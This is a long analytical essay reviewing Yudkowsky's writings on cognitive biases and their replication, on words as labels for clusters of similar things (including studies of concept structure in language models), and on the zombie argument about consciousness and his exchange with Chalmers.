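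For human lives, the evidence is that the amount people will pay rises far too slowly as the stakes grow. Yudkowsky cited a survey about chlorinated drinking water in which the stated risk of death went up 600 times and the amount people would pay went up four times. The 2017 Swedish study *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* found no higher payments for a larger improvement in health, though people may have misunderstood the small probabilities. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, a 2026 brain-imaging study with a very small sample, 25 people read headlines about dangers to money and to lives. Their brain responses grew with the amount of money at risk, but shrank as the number of lives at risk in their own country grew. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists a mixed result for a repeat of another well-known experiment on feeling and quantity, with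 a smaller effect than the original. The evidence suggests that people respond too little to large numbers, but the bird study is poor evidence that numbers hardly matter to them.

### Priming

In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues gave students jumbled sentences to put in order. Some students' sentences included words linked with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". An assistant with a hidden stopwatch then timed the students as they walked down the corridor. According to PSU Psychology's *A replication failure*, those who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds to cover 9.75 metres, and the others took 7.30.

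Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) notes that Bargh's two experiments each had just 30 people and a very large effect. Researchers who made the same comparison in 1998 found differences of 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, against Bargh's 1.04 and 0.79, and could not distinguish them from chance. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found no slowdown, but in a second experiment they found one when the experimenters had been led to expect it. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior* lists two attempts to repeat Bargh's walking study, both of which failed, and FORRT's *Keeping One's Distance* lists two more failures for a different priming effect that Bargh had reported. In the Many Labs project, glimpses of the American flag and of money had no effect on people's political and economic views.

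A narrower kind of priming is well established: people recognize the word "nurse" a little faster just after reading "doctor". Yudkowsky claimed a stronger effect in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he wrote that a glimpse of a single word strongly influences estimates of probability, and asked how much damage a two-hour film must do. In 2021, Lukas Röseler and colleagues tried to anchor people's estimates with numbers shown too briefly to notice, and failed twice.

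### Are the biases really mistakes?

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many supposed biases are sensible behaviour. On his account, people in the Linda experiment reasonably assume that the experimenter told them about her politics for a reason, and "probable" in everyday English can mean "plausible". He also thinks people reason better about counts than about the probability of a single event. When Klaus Fiedler asked people in 1988 to imagine 100 women like Linda and say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the share making the mistake fell from 91% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that asking for counts reduced the error.

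Gigerenzer is right that the wording matters a great deal, but wording does not explain the whole effect. The students betting on the die did not have to interpret "probable". Kahneman later ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, and with Barbara Mellers as referee. In these experiments, asking for counts did not always remove the effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that work, got the same result, and found no sign that misreading "and" was responsible.

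Gigerenzer has a stronger case against some of the other evidence. Yudkowsky's first example of a bias is that people wrongly think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words beginning with R come to mind more easily. But most consonants are more common at the start of a word, and Tversky and Kahneman had tested only five that are not. A person who guessed "first" for every consonant would usually be right. Gigerenzer and colleagues also found in 1991 that overconfidence vanished when they replaced the tricky questions typical of such tests with comparisons of randomly chosen German cities. This explanation works less well when people have to give a range. In one experiment that Yudkowsky described, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside them 43% of the time.

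### Why people might neglect extinction

Yudkowsky used floods to show how experience can mislead. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams prevent the small floods, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain, and the average yearly damage goes up. He expected people to misjudge the risk of extinction in the same way.

He thought hindsight would make this worse. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the warnings about its rubber seals looked obvious. But to prevent the accident, engineers would have had to act on every warning that seemed equally serious at the time, and people easily forget how much that would have required.

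The conjunction fallacy affects which dangers people prepare for. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. Yudkowsky suggested that people might likewise pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnology attack by China than for defences against a nanotechnology attack from anyone. The fallacy can also make a plan for keeping humanity safe too reassuring. If the plan works only when five things all go right, each extra detail makes it sound better but less likely to work.

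Yudkowsky's last example was the bystander effect. In a 1960s experiment, smoke came under the door of a waiting room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did so when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about extinction may also be taking their cue from others. Help seems more common in real emergencies. When Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public fights in three countries, they saw at least one bystander intervene in nine out of ten.

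None of these experiments was about extinction, and Yudkowsky said someone ought to run some that were. Stefan Schubert and colleagues did so in 2019, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most saw a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. When the researchers asked people to think about the long-term future, many more judged extinction uniquely bad.

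The claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous does not depend on these experiments, since none of them is about machines. Yudkowsky needed them to explain why intelligent people might ignore the danger, and why a team might wrongly believe its AI was safe. The second explanation is better supported, because there is good evidence for confirmation bias, overconfidence, the planning fallacy and conformity, all of which can affect an engineering team. His explanation of public indifference relies more on scope insensitivity and on the flood examples, which are suggestive at best. The priming experiments are not essential to either explanation.

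### The same errors can inflate fear

The Linda experiment gives reason to distrust vivid, detailed stories, such as one about an AI that escapes its makers and turns the planet into paperclips. Frightened people also overreact. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 of them died on the roads as a result.

Yudkowsky made part of this argument himself. In the essay on fictional evidence, he complained that people who heard he worked on AI usually brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They did not believe the films, but treated them as examples from history. A novelist also has to choose one course of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings, and cannot write "I don't know". Asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, picks one future out of an enormous number with almost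 no evidence for choosing it. This point about evidence does not depend on priming, and applies to Yudkowsky's own scenarios as much as to Hollywood's. In the biases chapter, he admitted that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and called the estimate "complete gibberish".

Yudkowsky's two explanations imply opposite errors. If people judge danger by how easily examples come to mind, they should underrate extinction, which nobody has seen, but overrate a robot uprising, which is familiar from films. Yudkowsky answered that films suggest the wrong kind of danger, a long struggle against robot armies instead of a superintelligence that wins almost at once. He may be right, but the psychology alone is not enough to tell whether people fear AI too much or too little.

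In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky warned that readers could use the research to dismiss arguments they disliked. He once told his mother that experts who claim to be 99% sure are right only about 70% of the time, then hastily added that she should apply this to herself too. She replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time. He also cited Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students who knew most about politics were the quickest to find fault with the side they disliked, and reading both sides left people further apart. Later experiments cast doubt on that last result. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, those on both sides moved toward the evidence.

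Yudkowsky's remedy was to argue about the facts first. He wrote in the chapter that any uncomfortable truth will seem to fit the pattern of at least one bias, so pointing out a bias does not show whether a claim is true.

### Whether training helps

Some experiments in Yudkowsky's chapter tested whether warnings or training reduced bias, and the results were discouraging. In one, people judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Only 24% of those who did not know that the flood had happened thought so, compared with 57% of those who did. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference, and 56% of them blamed the city. The researchers who had asked for 98% ranges also tried training people. Before the training, the answer fell outside the range 34% of the time. After a long explanation and feedback on their own mistakes, it still did so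 19% of the time.

Later studies of training against bias had better results. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single training video or computer game reduced several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, and that much of the improvement lasted at least two months. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues then gave similar training to graduate students who also had to solve a business case based on the *Challenger* launch, without telling them that the two were connected. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the solution that merely confirmed their first idea. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues note that even a short explanation in plain language can help people with questions like the Linda problem.

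Changing how a question is presented, rather than the person answering it, can also improve judgement. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave doctors medical problems like the mammogram example. The doctors answered about 10% correctly when the figures were percentages, and 46% when they were counts of patients.

The most relevant evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. In a US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training in probability made forecasts of world events 6% to 11% more accurate. But those forecasters soon found out whether they were right, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in such tournaments. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and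 the specialists' was 3%. Months of discussion hardly changed either figure. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' good record on events such as elections and wars had been little help in forecasting AI.

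## Words as labels for clusters of similar things

In February and March 2008, Yudkowsky wrote "A Human's Guide to Words", a series about another source of error, the words people think with. He rejected the traditional idea that a word stands for its definition and proposed instead that a word labels a group of things that resemble one another. This statistical account has precursors in Wittgenstein, Quine and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The argument about AI draws on it, because nobody can give a machine the goal of making people happy without somehow conveying what counts as a person and what counts as happiness.

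In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky pictured every object as a point in a space with a dimension for each attribute. A robin's position on the mass dimension is about 0.07 kilograms, and it has other positions for volume, colour and so on. Heavier robins tend to be bigger, so they fall roughly along a line on a graph of mass against volume. Similar objects lie close together in this space, and the word "bird" names a crowded region with robins, sparrows and pigeons in the middle, eagles nearby, and penguins and ostriches further out.

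A definition, then, is a rough pointer to a cluster. "Feathered flying things" leaves out penguins, but a listener can still tell that it means birds. A natural cluster may have no property that all its members share and everything else lacks. Humans typically have ten fingers, for example, but a man with nine is still human. Mathematics is an exception, since a shape is a triangle if and only if it fits the definition.

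### Bleggs and rubes

Yudkowsky introduced the main example of the series, a factory, in *Disguised Queries*. A new worker has to sort blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. Bleggs also turn out to be furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a furry, flexible purple egg comes along the conveyor belt, the supervisor calls it a blegg without hesitation, although bleggs are supposed to be blue.

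The factory wants bleggs and rubes sorted because bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. But the metal does not strictly define the two groups. Vanadium is in 98% of ordinary bleggs, 95% of purple ones and 92% of hard ones, and the other 2% of ordinary bleggs contain palladium. Nearly all bleggs also glow in the dark, and those with palladium glow just as often as the rest.

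A blue, furry egg with palladium inside therefore belongs in the rube bin, but anyone who wants to know whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. "Is it a blegg?" can mean "Does it go in the blegg bin?" or "Will it glow?", and for this egg the answers differ. Yudkowsky thought arguments over whether atheism is a religion work the same way. The people arguing want to settle something else, such as whether atheists reason better than believers or whether atheism is less likely to lead to violence, and they can't settle that with a dictionary.

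### Why the question persists

In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky compared two small networks that could predict an object's hidden attributes from the visible ones. Both have units for colour, shape, texture, glow and metal. In Network 1, every unit connects to every other, which takes ten connections. If an object is furry and egg-shaped, the texture and shape units activate the units for glowing and for vanadium, and no unit stands for "blegg". Network 2 adds a central unit for the category, and the other five connect only to it. The observed attributes activate the category unit, which then activates the rest.

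For 100 attributes, Network 2 needs only 100 connections, while Network 1 needs 4,950. Network 1 can also count the same evidence twice, because a guess that an object glows supports a guess that it contains vanadium, which in turn supports the guess that it glows. But Network 1 handles exceptions better, such as red furry objects that otherwise resemble bleggs but never glow. Neither network can easily represent a case where two attributes are each evidence of vanadium but together indicate palladium. Yudkowsky said that neither was biologically realistic, but guessed that the brain was closer to Network 2 because evolution favours whatever is fast and uses few resources.

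*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* uses this guess to explain a familiar kind of pointless argument. Suppose someone has checked everything about an object and found it blue, egg-shaped, furry, glowing in the dark and containing palladium. Every unit in Network 1 now has a known value, but the category unit in Network 2 can still be more or less active because no observation sets it directly. Yudkowsky suggested that to a mind built like Network 2, this feels like an unanswered question about whether the object is really a blegg.

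Astronomers know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass, yet people still ask whether it is a planet. They also ask whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound, because sound waves and the experience of hearing usually occur together and the word "sound" covers both. When such questions remain after the facts are known, people do not notice that the questions come from their own way of classifying. Similarly, someone looking at a green cup is not aware of seeing an image that the brain has put together.

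*Categorisation and Concepts*, on the Alignment Forum, quotes an admirer who thought the essay solved "something like 25% of extant philosophical problems". The essay's psychological claim is a conjecture that Yudkowsky drew from a diagram and did not test. He also concluded that once every attribute of an object is known, calling it a blegg predicts nothing more about it. This practical conclusion is safer because it does not depend on how brains work. People may still have to decide what to do, such as whether a law about vehicles in a park covers skateboards, and no further fact about skateboards will settle that.

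Yudkowsky's remedy for such arguments was to ban the disputed word and all its synonyms. In his summary of the series, *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, Albert and Barry disagree about the tree. Without the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes vibrations in the air, and Barry has to say that it causes no experience of hearing. They find that they agree. If "vibrations" causes trouble too, they can ban that and talk about pressure waves. A person thinking alone can also use the technique, for example by avoiding the word "education" when asking what actually happens in schools. Replacing words with other words has to stop somewhere, so to explain "red", Yudkowsky advised pointing to a stop sign and an apple.

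### Counting the possible categories

Suppose objects differ in only three ways: each is blue or not, egg-shaped or not, and furry or not. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A category includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible categories. According to LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace*, n yes-or-no attributes give 2^n kinds of object and 2^(2^n) categories.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Kinds of object | Possible categories |
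|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 2^(2^40) |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^(2^65,536) |

The last row is the example in *Magical Categories*. A 256-by-256-pixel image has 65,536 pixels, each black or white. The number of possible images, 2^65,536, has 19,729 digits. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide those images into two groups, such as pictures of a smile and everything else.

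A learner that treated all categories as equally likely could never generalize. With eight kinds of object, for example, there are 256 possible categories. After a teacher has labelled seven of the kinds, two categories still fit all the labels. One includes the eighth kind and the other excludes it, so the learner knows no more about the eighth kind than it did at the start.

To do better, a learner has to favour some categories before it sees any examples, which researchers call inductive bias. For example, it might consider only rules that, for each attribute, require a yes, require a no, or ignore it. With three attributes, that leaves 27 rules, or 28 with the rule that nothing qualifies, and five examples are enough if each eliminates half of the remaining rules. Yudkowsky calculated in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that with 40 attributes, such a learner needs about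 64 examples, while an unrestricted one needs more than a trillion.

A program restricted to certain categories can't learn the right one if it falls outside them. Yudkowsky borrowed a textbook example of a program that learns which days are good for tennis. With 24 kinds of day there are 16,777,216 possible categories, and the program can represent only 109 of them. "Sunny or warm" is not among them, so the program could never learn it. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is much less restrictive, since it rules out no computable category and only makes the complicated ones less likely.

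The count proves that every learner needs preferences of some kind, but it doesn't show whether a particular learner's preferences match a person's. This matters because Yudkowsky uses the count to argue against a proposal to teach an AI about happiness from examples.

### Whether a boundary can be a mistake

Yudkowsky objected to defending an odd use of a word by saying that people can define it any way they like. He compared this to a driver on thin ice who sees no reason to turn the steering wheel one way more than another. He thought a good category should pick out an unusually dense cluster of similar things, so that knowing some of a thing's attributes helps to predict others. If people with green eyes are no more likely than anyone else to have black hair, and green-eyed, black-haired people have nothing else in common, a special word for them is useless. The category's boundary should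 also be simple, because a complicated boundary drawn to fit every case seen so far would not help to predict new ones.

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, someone lists salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, calls them "fish", and insists that a list cannot be wrong. Yudkowsky told this person to "stop playing games" and admit that dolphins do not belong. The example is awkward because fish do not form a complete branch of the evolutionary tree, as David Gerard noted in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of *Where to Draw the Boundary?*. A trout is more closely related to a dolphin than to a shark, so ancestry gives no reason to remove only the dolphins.

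Other readers objected that words do more than help with prediction. One of them, Ben Jones, imagined that he collected vanadium and needed a word, "sparg", for rocks that contained it and were small enough to carry. A rock's size doesn't indicate whether it contains vanadium, but the word would still save him time. Someone replied that spargs do have something else in common, because Ben takes them home. This reply preserves the rule, but only if a person's purposes count among the attributes that a category can predict.

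### The dispute over social purposes

Scott Alexander gave purposes a much larger role in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He imagined a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag* (Hebrew for "fish"). Solomon replies that a *dag* is a finned creature that swims in the sea. He wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag has the ships. Alexander accepted as fact that whales have tiny hairs, but argued that whether they are fish is negotiable.

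Alexander compared categories to national borders. Turkey owned a tomb a few metres across inside Syria because an ancestor of the Ottomans was buried there. Such a border may be inconvenient but cannot be false. He then applied the argument to transgender people. Some people classify men and women by chromosomes, and others by how people identify themselves. He held that neither system is factually wrong, and that using the second is kinder and can save lives.

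Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, spent several years arguing against this. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, he explained that he wrote so much about language because he thought many people were getting it wrong for political convenience, especially on transgender issues. He wrote *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) as an unannounced reply to Alexander's essay and Yudkowsky's 2018 Twitter thread. His central point, in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), is that a category is a probabilistic model. People make predictions from the words they hear, so moving a category's boundary changes what they expect. One exchange added a third kind of object, the "adapted blegg", to the factory example. The worker thinks of it separately from ordinary bleggs, whatever its official name, because she cannot make the same predictions about it.

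Davis argued that redefining a word doesn't change a fact that people are unhappy about. He accepted that a word can have several senses. "Water" sometimes includes ice, and a person who asks for water and gets ice can explain which they meant without offending anyone. He complained that people who try to clarify "woman" in the same way meet with hostility. A commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that people who want to be treated as women are also a real group, and saw nothing wrong with naming it. The most popular comment on Davis's *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) began by observing that other people sometimes care about different regularities.

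The dolphin example came up again in 2021, when Nate Soares of MIRI rejected the idea that ancestry is the one true way to classify living things. Davis answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* that clear-cut features make good definitions because strangers can easily agree on what has them, even if most of a word's usefulness comes from vaguer similarities.

The two sides agree more than the length of their quarrel suggests. Alexander agreed that a category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, and Davis agreed that different senses suit different contexts. Someone has to choose which attributes matter before the mathematics of clusters can show which boundary predicts best. Solomon, for example, cares about ships, while a biologist cares about descent. In The MIT Press Reader's *How We Sort the World*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy likewise calls categories partly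 but not completely arbitrary. Davis has the stronger argument about familiar words. They carry old expectations, so a new boundary can mislead people who don't know that it has moved. Philosophy cannot settle how often that happens with any particular word, because it depends on what listeners actually infer from the word.

### Concepts in neural networks

Language models partly test the cluster account, because they learn words from text without anyone programming in definitions. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space similar to Yudkowsky's, except that a single dimension may not match any attribute a person would recognize.

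*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared these points with categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's. The experiments covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and included people's ratings of how typical each item was. The paper used a standard algorithm to group each model's points by distance, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 meaning chance and 1 a perfect match.

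More than 40 models were tested, and all of them beat chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the points at a model's input and 0.55 at its best internal layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, which equaled or beat the scores of models a hundred times its size. In one model tracked through training, most of the match appeared in the first tenth of the training. Yudkowsky was right that a learner can find such clusters without definitions. But the models learned from text written by people who already used words like "bird", so the models may have picked up human habits of sorting instead of finding the same clusters independently.

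The models did much worse on typicality. If typical birds lie near the centre of the cluster, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers compared these distances with people's typicality ratings and found a correlation of 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind that now generate text. These figures describe the points for single words, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 because their internal representations are not public.

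Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their measure penalizes groups whose members are spread far apart. This favours the models, because the algorithm that produced their groups minimizes that spread, and nobody designed the human categories to do so. The measure showed no clear relation to the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge.

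Neither of Yudkowsky's diagrams looks much like these models. The researchers recovered the categories from the positions of whole points, without looking for a unit that stood for each category. The models resemble Network 1 in this way, but they pass signals forward through their layers, so the signals don't circle endlessly as they do in Network 1. If brains store categories in a similar way, a spare unit in the middle cannot be the reason people keep asking whether Pluto is really a planet.

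## Thought experiments about consciousness and free will

The case for concern about AI assumes that minds are physical processes. Many philosophers doubt that conscious experience is physical, and David Chalmers gave the best-known modern argument for their view. Yudkowsky wrote a long reply in April 2008, and Chalmers answered him in the comments. Both relied mostly on thought experiments.

### The zombie argument

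A philosopher's zombie is a copy of a person, identical down to the last atom, that has no experiences. It talks, laughs and complains of toothache just as the person would, but it feels nothing. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, set out the argument in four lines:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
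4. So consciousness is not physical.

"Conceivable" means the idea contains no contradiction, even on careful reflection. "Metaphysically possible" means zombies could have existed in some universe, perhaps one with different laws of nature. Chalmers thinks they probably could not exist in this one. He explained the third line with an image borrowed from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If zombies are possible, then after creating every particle in the universe, God would have had more work to do to make anyone conscious.

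Chalmers supported the first line by separating two kinds of problem. What he called the "easy problems", many of them still unsolved, include how people tell colours apart and how they report what they see. Scientists can solve these by finding a mechanism that performs the function. The "hard problem" is why any of this activity comes with experience. He argued that physics describes only structure and function, and that someone could know all of that about a brain without knowing what it is like to see red. He rejects the comparison with life, which also once seemed mysterious, because biologists had to explain functions such as growth and reproduction, and he thinks experience is not a function.

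### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that zombies seem easy to imagine because people think of consciousness as a listener who hears their thoughts. When someone opens the refrigerator and thinks, "Darn, I'm out of orange juice," it seems possible to remove the listener and leave the thought. But people can also notice their own awareness, think "I am aware that I am aware", and say so out loud, in which case the listener seems to have caused their lips to move.

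A zombie would say the same words as a conscious person, for the same physical reasons. Chalmers had accepted this in his 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*, which describes his zombie twin writing chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness. Yudkowsky nominated this acceptance as "the largest bullet ever bitten in the history of time". If physics alone explains why the twin writes, it also explains why Chalmers writes, and his experience plays no part. The view that experience exists but has no physical effects is called epiphenomenalism.

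Yudkowsky then asked how an epiphenomenalist, who holds that consciousness has no physical effects, could be justified in believing in consciousness. A person's zombie twin, physically identical but not conscious, would come to believe it was conscious by the same process, and would be wrong. Chalmers answered that having a red experience itself justifies believing in it, and the twin has no such experience. Yudkowsky replied that Chalmers had typed this answer with physical fingers, so if epiphenomenalism were true, his experience could not have contributed to what he wrote. Yudkowsky argued that if an AI found a part of its own reasoning that would report consciousness whether or not there was any, it would treat that part as a bug.

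Yudkowsky also appealed to Occam's razor. An epiphenomenalist has to assume conscious experience, a separate physical reason why people talk about it, and a law that makes the talk match the experience. Descartes had to assume only a soul that acts on the brain, and a materialist has to assume only a physical process that nobody yet understands. Yudkowsky preferred materialism but thought even Descartes had a simpler theory than the epiphenomenalists.

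The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that a law linking experience to matter is no more miraculous than any other law of nature. He also said that a zombie's words mean nothing, so the zombie is not wrong about anything. Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Zombie Responses*. He wrote that one AI could draw a map of Texas and another could fly there and check the highways, so the map can be accurate even if neither AI has conscious experience.

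Chappell mainly objected that Yudkowsky had called the zombie world strange without finding a contradiction in it. Yudkowsky answered that "consciousness" refers to whatever makes people say they have inner awareness, so the zombie world, which contains every cause of their saying so, must contain consciousness. But this argument works only if awareness causes the reports. Yudkowsky presented that as a probable fact about the world, and an epiphenomenalist can deny it without self-contradiction.

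He had a better point about the step from conceivable to possible. Someone can easily read through hundreds of conditions such as "A or B or not C" without noticing a conflict, but finding out whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them can be extremely hard. Similarly, people who imagine a zombie world haven't noticed a conflict between the facts about brains and the absence of experience, but they haven't checked every fact for one.

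### Chalmers's answer

In his comment, Chalmers pointed out that Yudkowsky was arguing against epiphenomenalism, "a much easier target" than the possibility of zombies. Chalmers believed zombies were possible but did not favour epiphenomenalism, and he thought the zombie argument left two other views open.

Interactionism holds that experience affects matter. In standard quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a mixture of states until someone measures it, and an interactionist might say that conscious observation produces the definite result. Russellian monism holds that physics describes what particles do but not what they are in themselves, and that their inner nature is experience or something from which experience arises. Experience then has effects because it is part of whatever carries out the processes that physics describes.

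Yudkowsky replied that zombies are possible if and only if consciousness is epiphenomenal. If a soul helps make neurons fire, a world without the soul would have neurons firing for no reason, and he thought that picturing such a world showed "an incomplete imagination". He found monism harder to assess and admitted he was still confused about some of the questions it raised.

Chalmers had the stronger argument in this exchange. A world where neurons fire for no reason would be very odd, but not contradictory. Monism is even less vulnerable to the objection. A monist can agree that experience causes people to talk about it, and add that in some other universe, something with the same structure but a different inner nature causes the same talk.

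In August 2023, a former admirer similarly argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* that the essay mistakes the zombie argument for a defence of epiphenomenalism. The criticism is largely fair, though Braddock's *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism* also took Chalmers's 1996 book to argue for that view. In his 2003 paper, Chalmers admitted that the book had set interactionism aside partly because it seemed to conflict with physics, a reason he now found "much too glib". But he published that paper, which treats all three views as worth investigating, five years before Yudkowsky's essay. Chappell had also told Yudkowsky in the comments that Chalmers was not committed to epiphenomenalism.

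The essay is therefore a strong argument against epiphenomenalism and a useful warning about trusting the imagination, but it does not refute the zombie argument.

### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers answered a question about zombies in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. The 2009 figures below come from Gizmodo, and the 2020 figures come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The two surveys covered different groups of philosophers, so the small changes may not reflect a shift in opinion.

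| Zombies are... | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Other answers | 25.1% | 24.2% |

About half agreed with Yudkowsky that zombies are impossible, but most of that half thought zombies were conceivable. They accepted the first premise of Chalmers's argument but rejected the second, often because people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible, such as water that is not H2O. Yudkowsky also used the water example, and he rejected that classification when Chappell grouped him with those who find zombies inconceivable.

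In a 2020 survey, 52% of philosophers favoured physicalism about the mind and 32% opposed it, so Yudkowsky's general position is respectable. Of those asked, 62% said that there is a hard problem of consciousness. Yudkowsky also called the zombie argument a candidate for "the most deranged idea in all of philosophy", though about a quarter of philosophers accept that zombies are possible.

### The generalized anti-zombie principle

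Yudkowsky wanted a rule that also covered changes that move some atoms. In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, he imagined a man across the room who says that flipping his switch will end your consciousness without affecting your brain. You would still talk about consciousness afterwards, for the same reasons as before, so you should expect to stay conscious. The principle is roughly that a change will not end your consciousness if it leaves the causes of your talk about consciousness largely unchanged.

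Strictly speaking, the switch does affect the brain. The gravity of a one-gram switch ten metres away accelerates each particle by about 6 × 10^-16 metres per second per second, far less than the random jiggling from body heat. Yudkowsky explained why this doesn't matter using what he called the key idea of reductionism. He held that physics has only one level, the level of fundamental particles, and that people describe the world on many levels because nobody could keep track of every particle. Flipping the switch changes the particles slightly but doesn't change any description in terms of neurons. He conceded that this version of the argument is about what people should expect and lacks the certainty he claimed for the original.

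In a harder case, a tiny robot surrounds a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes over its work between one signal and the next. Other robots then replace the remaining neurons one at a time. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Albert says the person would still be conscious, because they would go on talking about consciousness for the same reasons. Bernice answers that the robots would be a different cause of the same talk. Charles thinks the result would be conscious, but a new person.

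Yudkowsky sided with Albert and left his reasons for later essays. The principle alone is not enough to answer Bernice, because it leaves open whether the important cause is the pattern of signals or the living cells that send them. In the 2020 survey, 54% of philosophers thought a person whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would die, and 27% thought the person would survive. Some of the 54% may agree with Charles that the emulation would be conscious.

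### The lookup table

*GAZP vs. GLUT* discusses an objection based on the philosopher Ned Block's idea of a giant lookup table, which stores a ready-made response to every possible input. A table for multiplying any two whole numbers from 1 to 100 needs 10,000 entries. A table covering every conversation of 20 ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 850^200 entries, or about 7.6 × 10^585. A body controlled by such a table could write papers about consciousness just by looking up each word.

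Yudkowsky asked where the table came from, since hardly any possible table would produce sensible philosophy. He argued that if someone filled it in by simulating a human brain, the simulation was conscious and the table relayed its words like a telephone. If someone searched through random tables for one that sounded human, the consciousness was in whoever chose it. If the right table came up by pure chance, he thought it would not be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs.

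He could not recall anyone who thought such a table would be conscious. But according to hal's 1999 email *Re: Implementation*, the roboticist Hans Moravec had held that it was no less conscious than any other program that could pass for human in conversation. The case also shows a limit of the principle, because tracing talk about consciousness back to its source may lead to a conscious being somewhere without settling whether the thing doing the talking is conscious.

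In the first zombie essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes in conversations about consciousness by a thousand amateurs and produces equally plausible remarks. He thought it could do this without being conscious, because the people whose words it remixed were conscious. By the same reasoning, a language model's description of its inner life is weak evidence that it has one, though this doesn't prove that it has none. Lookup tables are still part of this debate. Julian (2026) used them in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* to argue against a paper by Erik Hoel that denies that language models like GPT-4 are conscious.

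### Dissolving a question

The earlier essay about bleggs and rubes explained why people keep asking whether an object is "really" a blegg after they know everything about it. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky turned this into a general method. The method is to work out what process in the brain makes a puzzling question seem like a question, rather than to answer it or prove it meaningless.

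Yudkowsky distinguished explaining how a confusion arises from explaining why it arises. The claim that people believe in free will because hopeful hunter-gatherers had more children, even if true, would not explain what happens in a person's head when a choice feels free. An explanation of how would break that feeling into steps that are not themselves confusing. He thought a question was properly dissolved when no sense of puzzlement remained, but he warned that people can feel finished when they are not.

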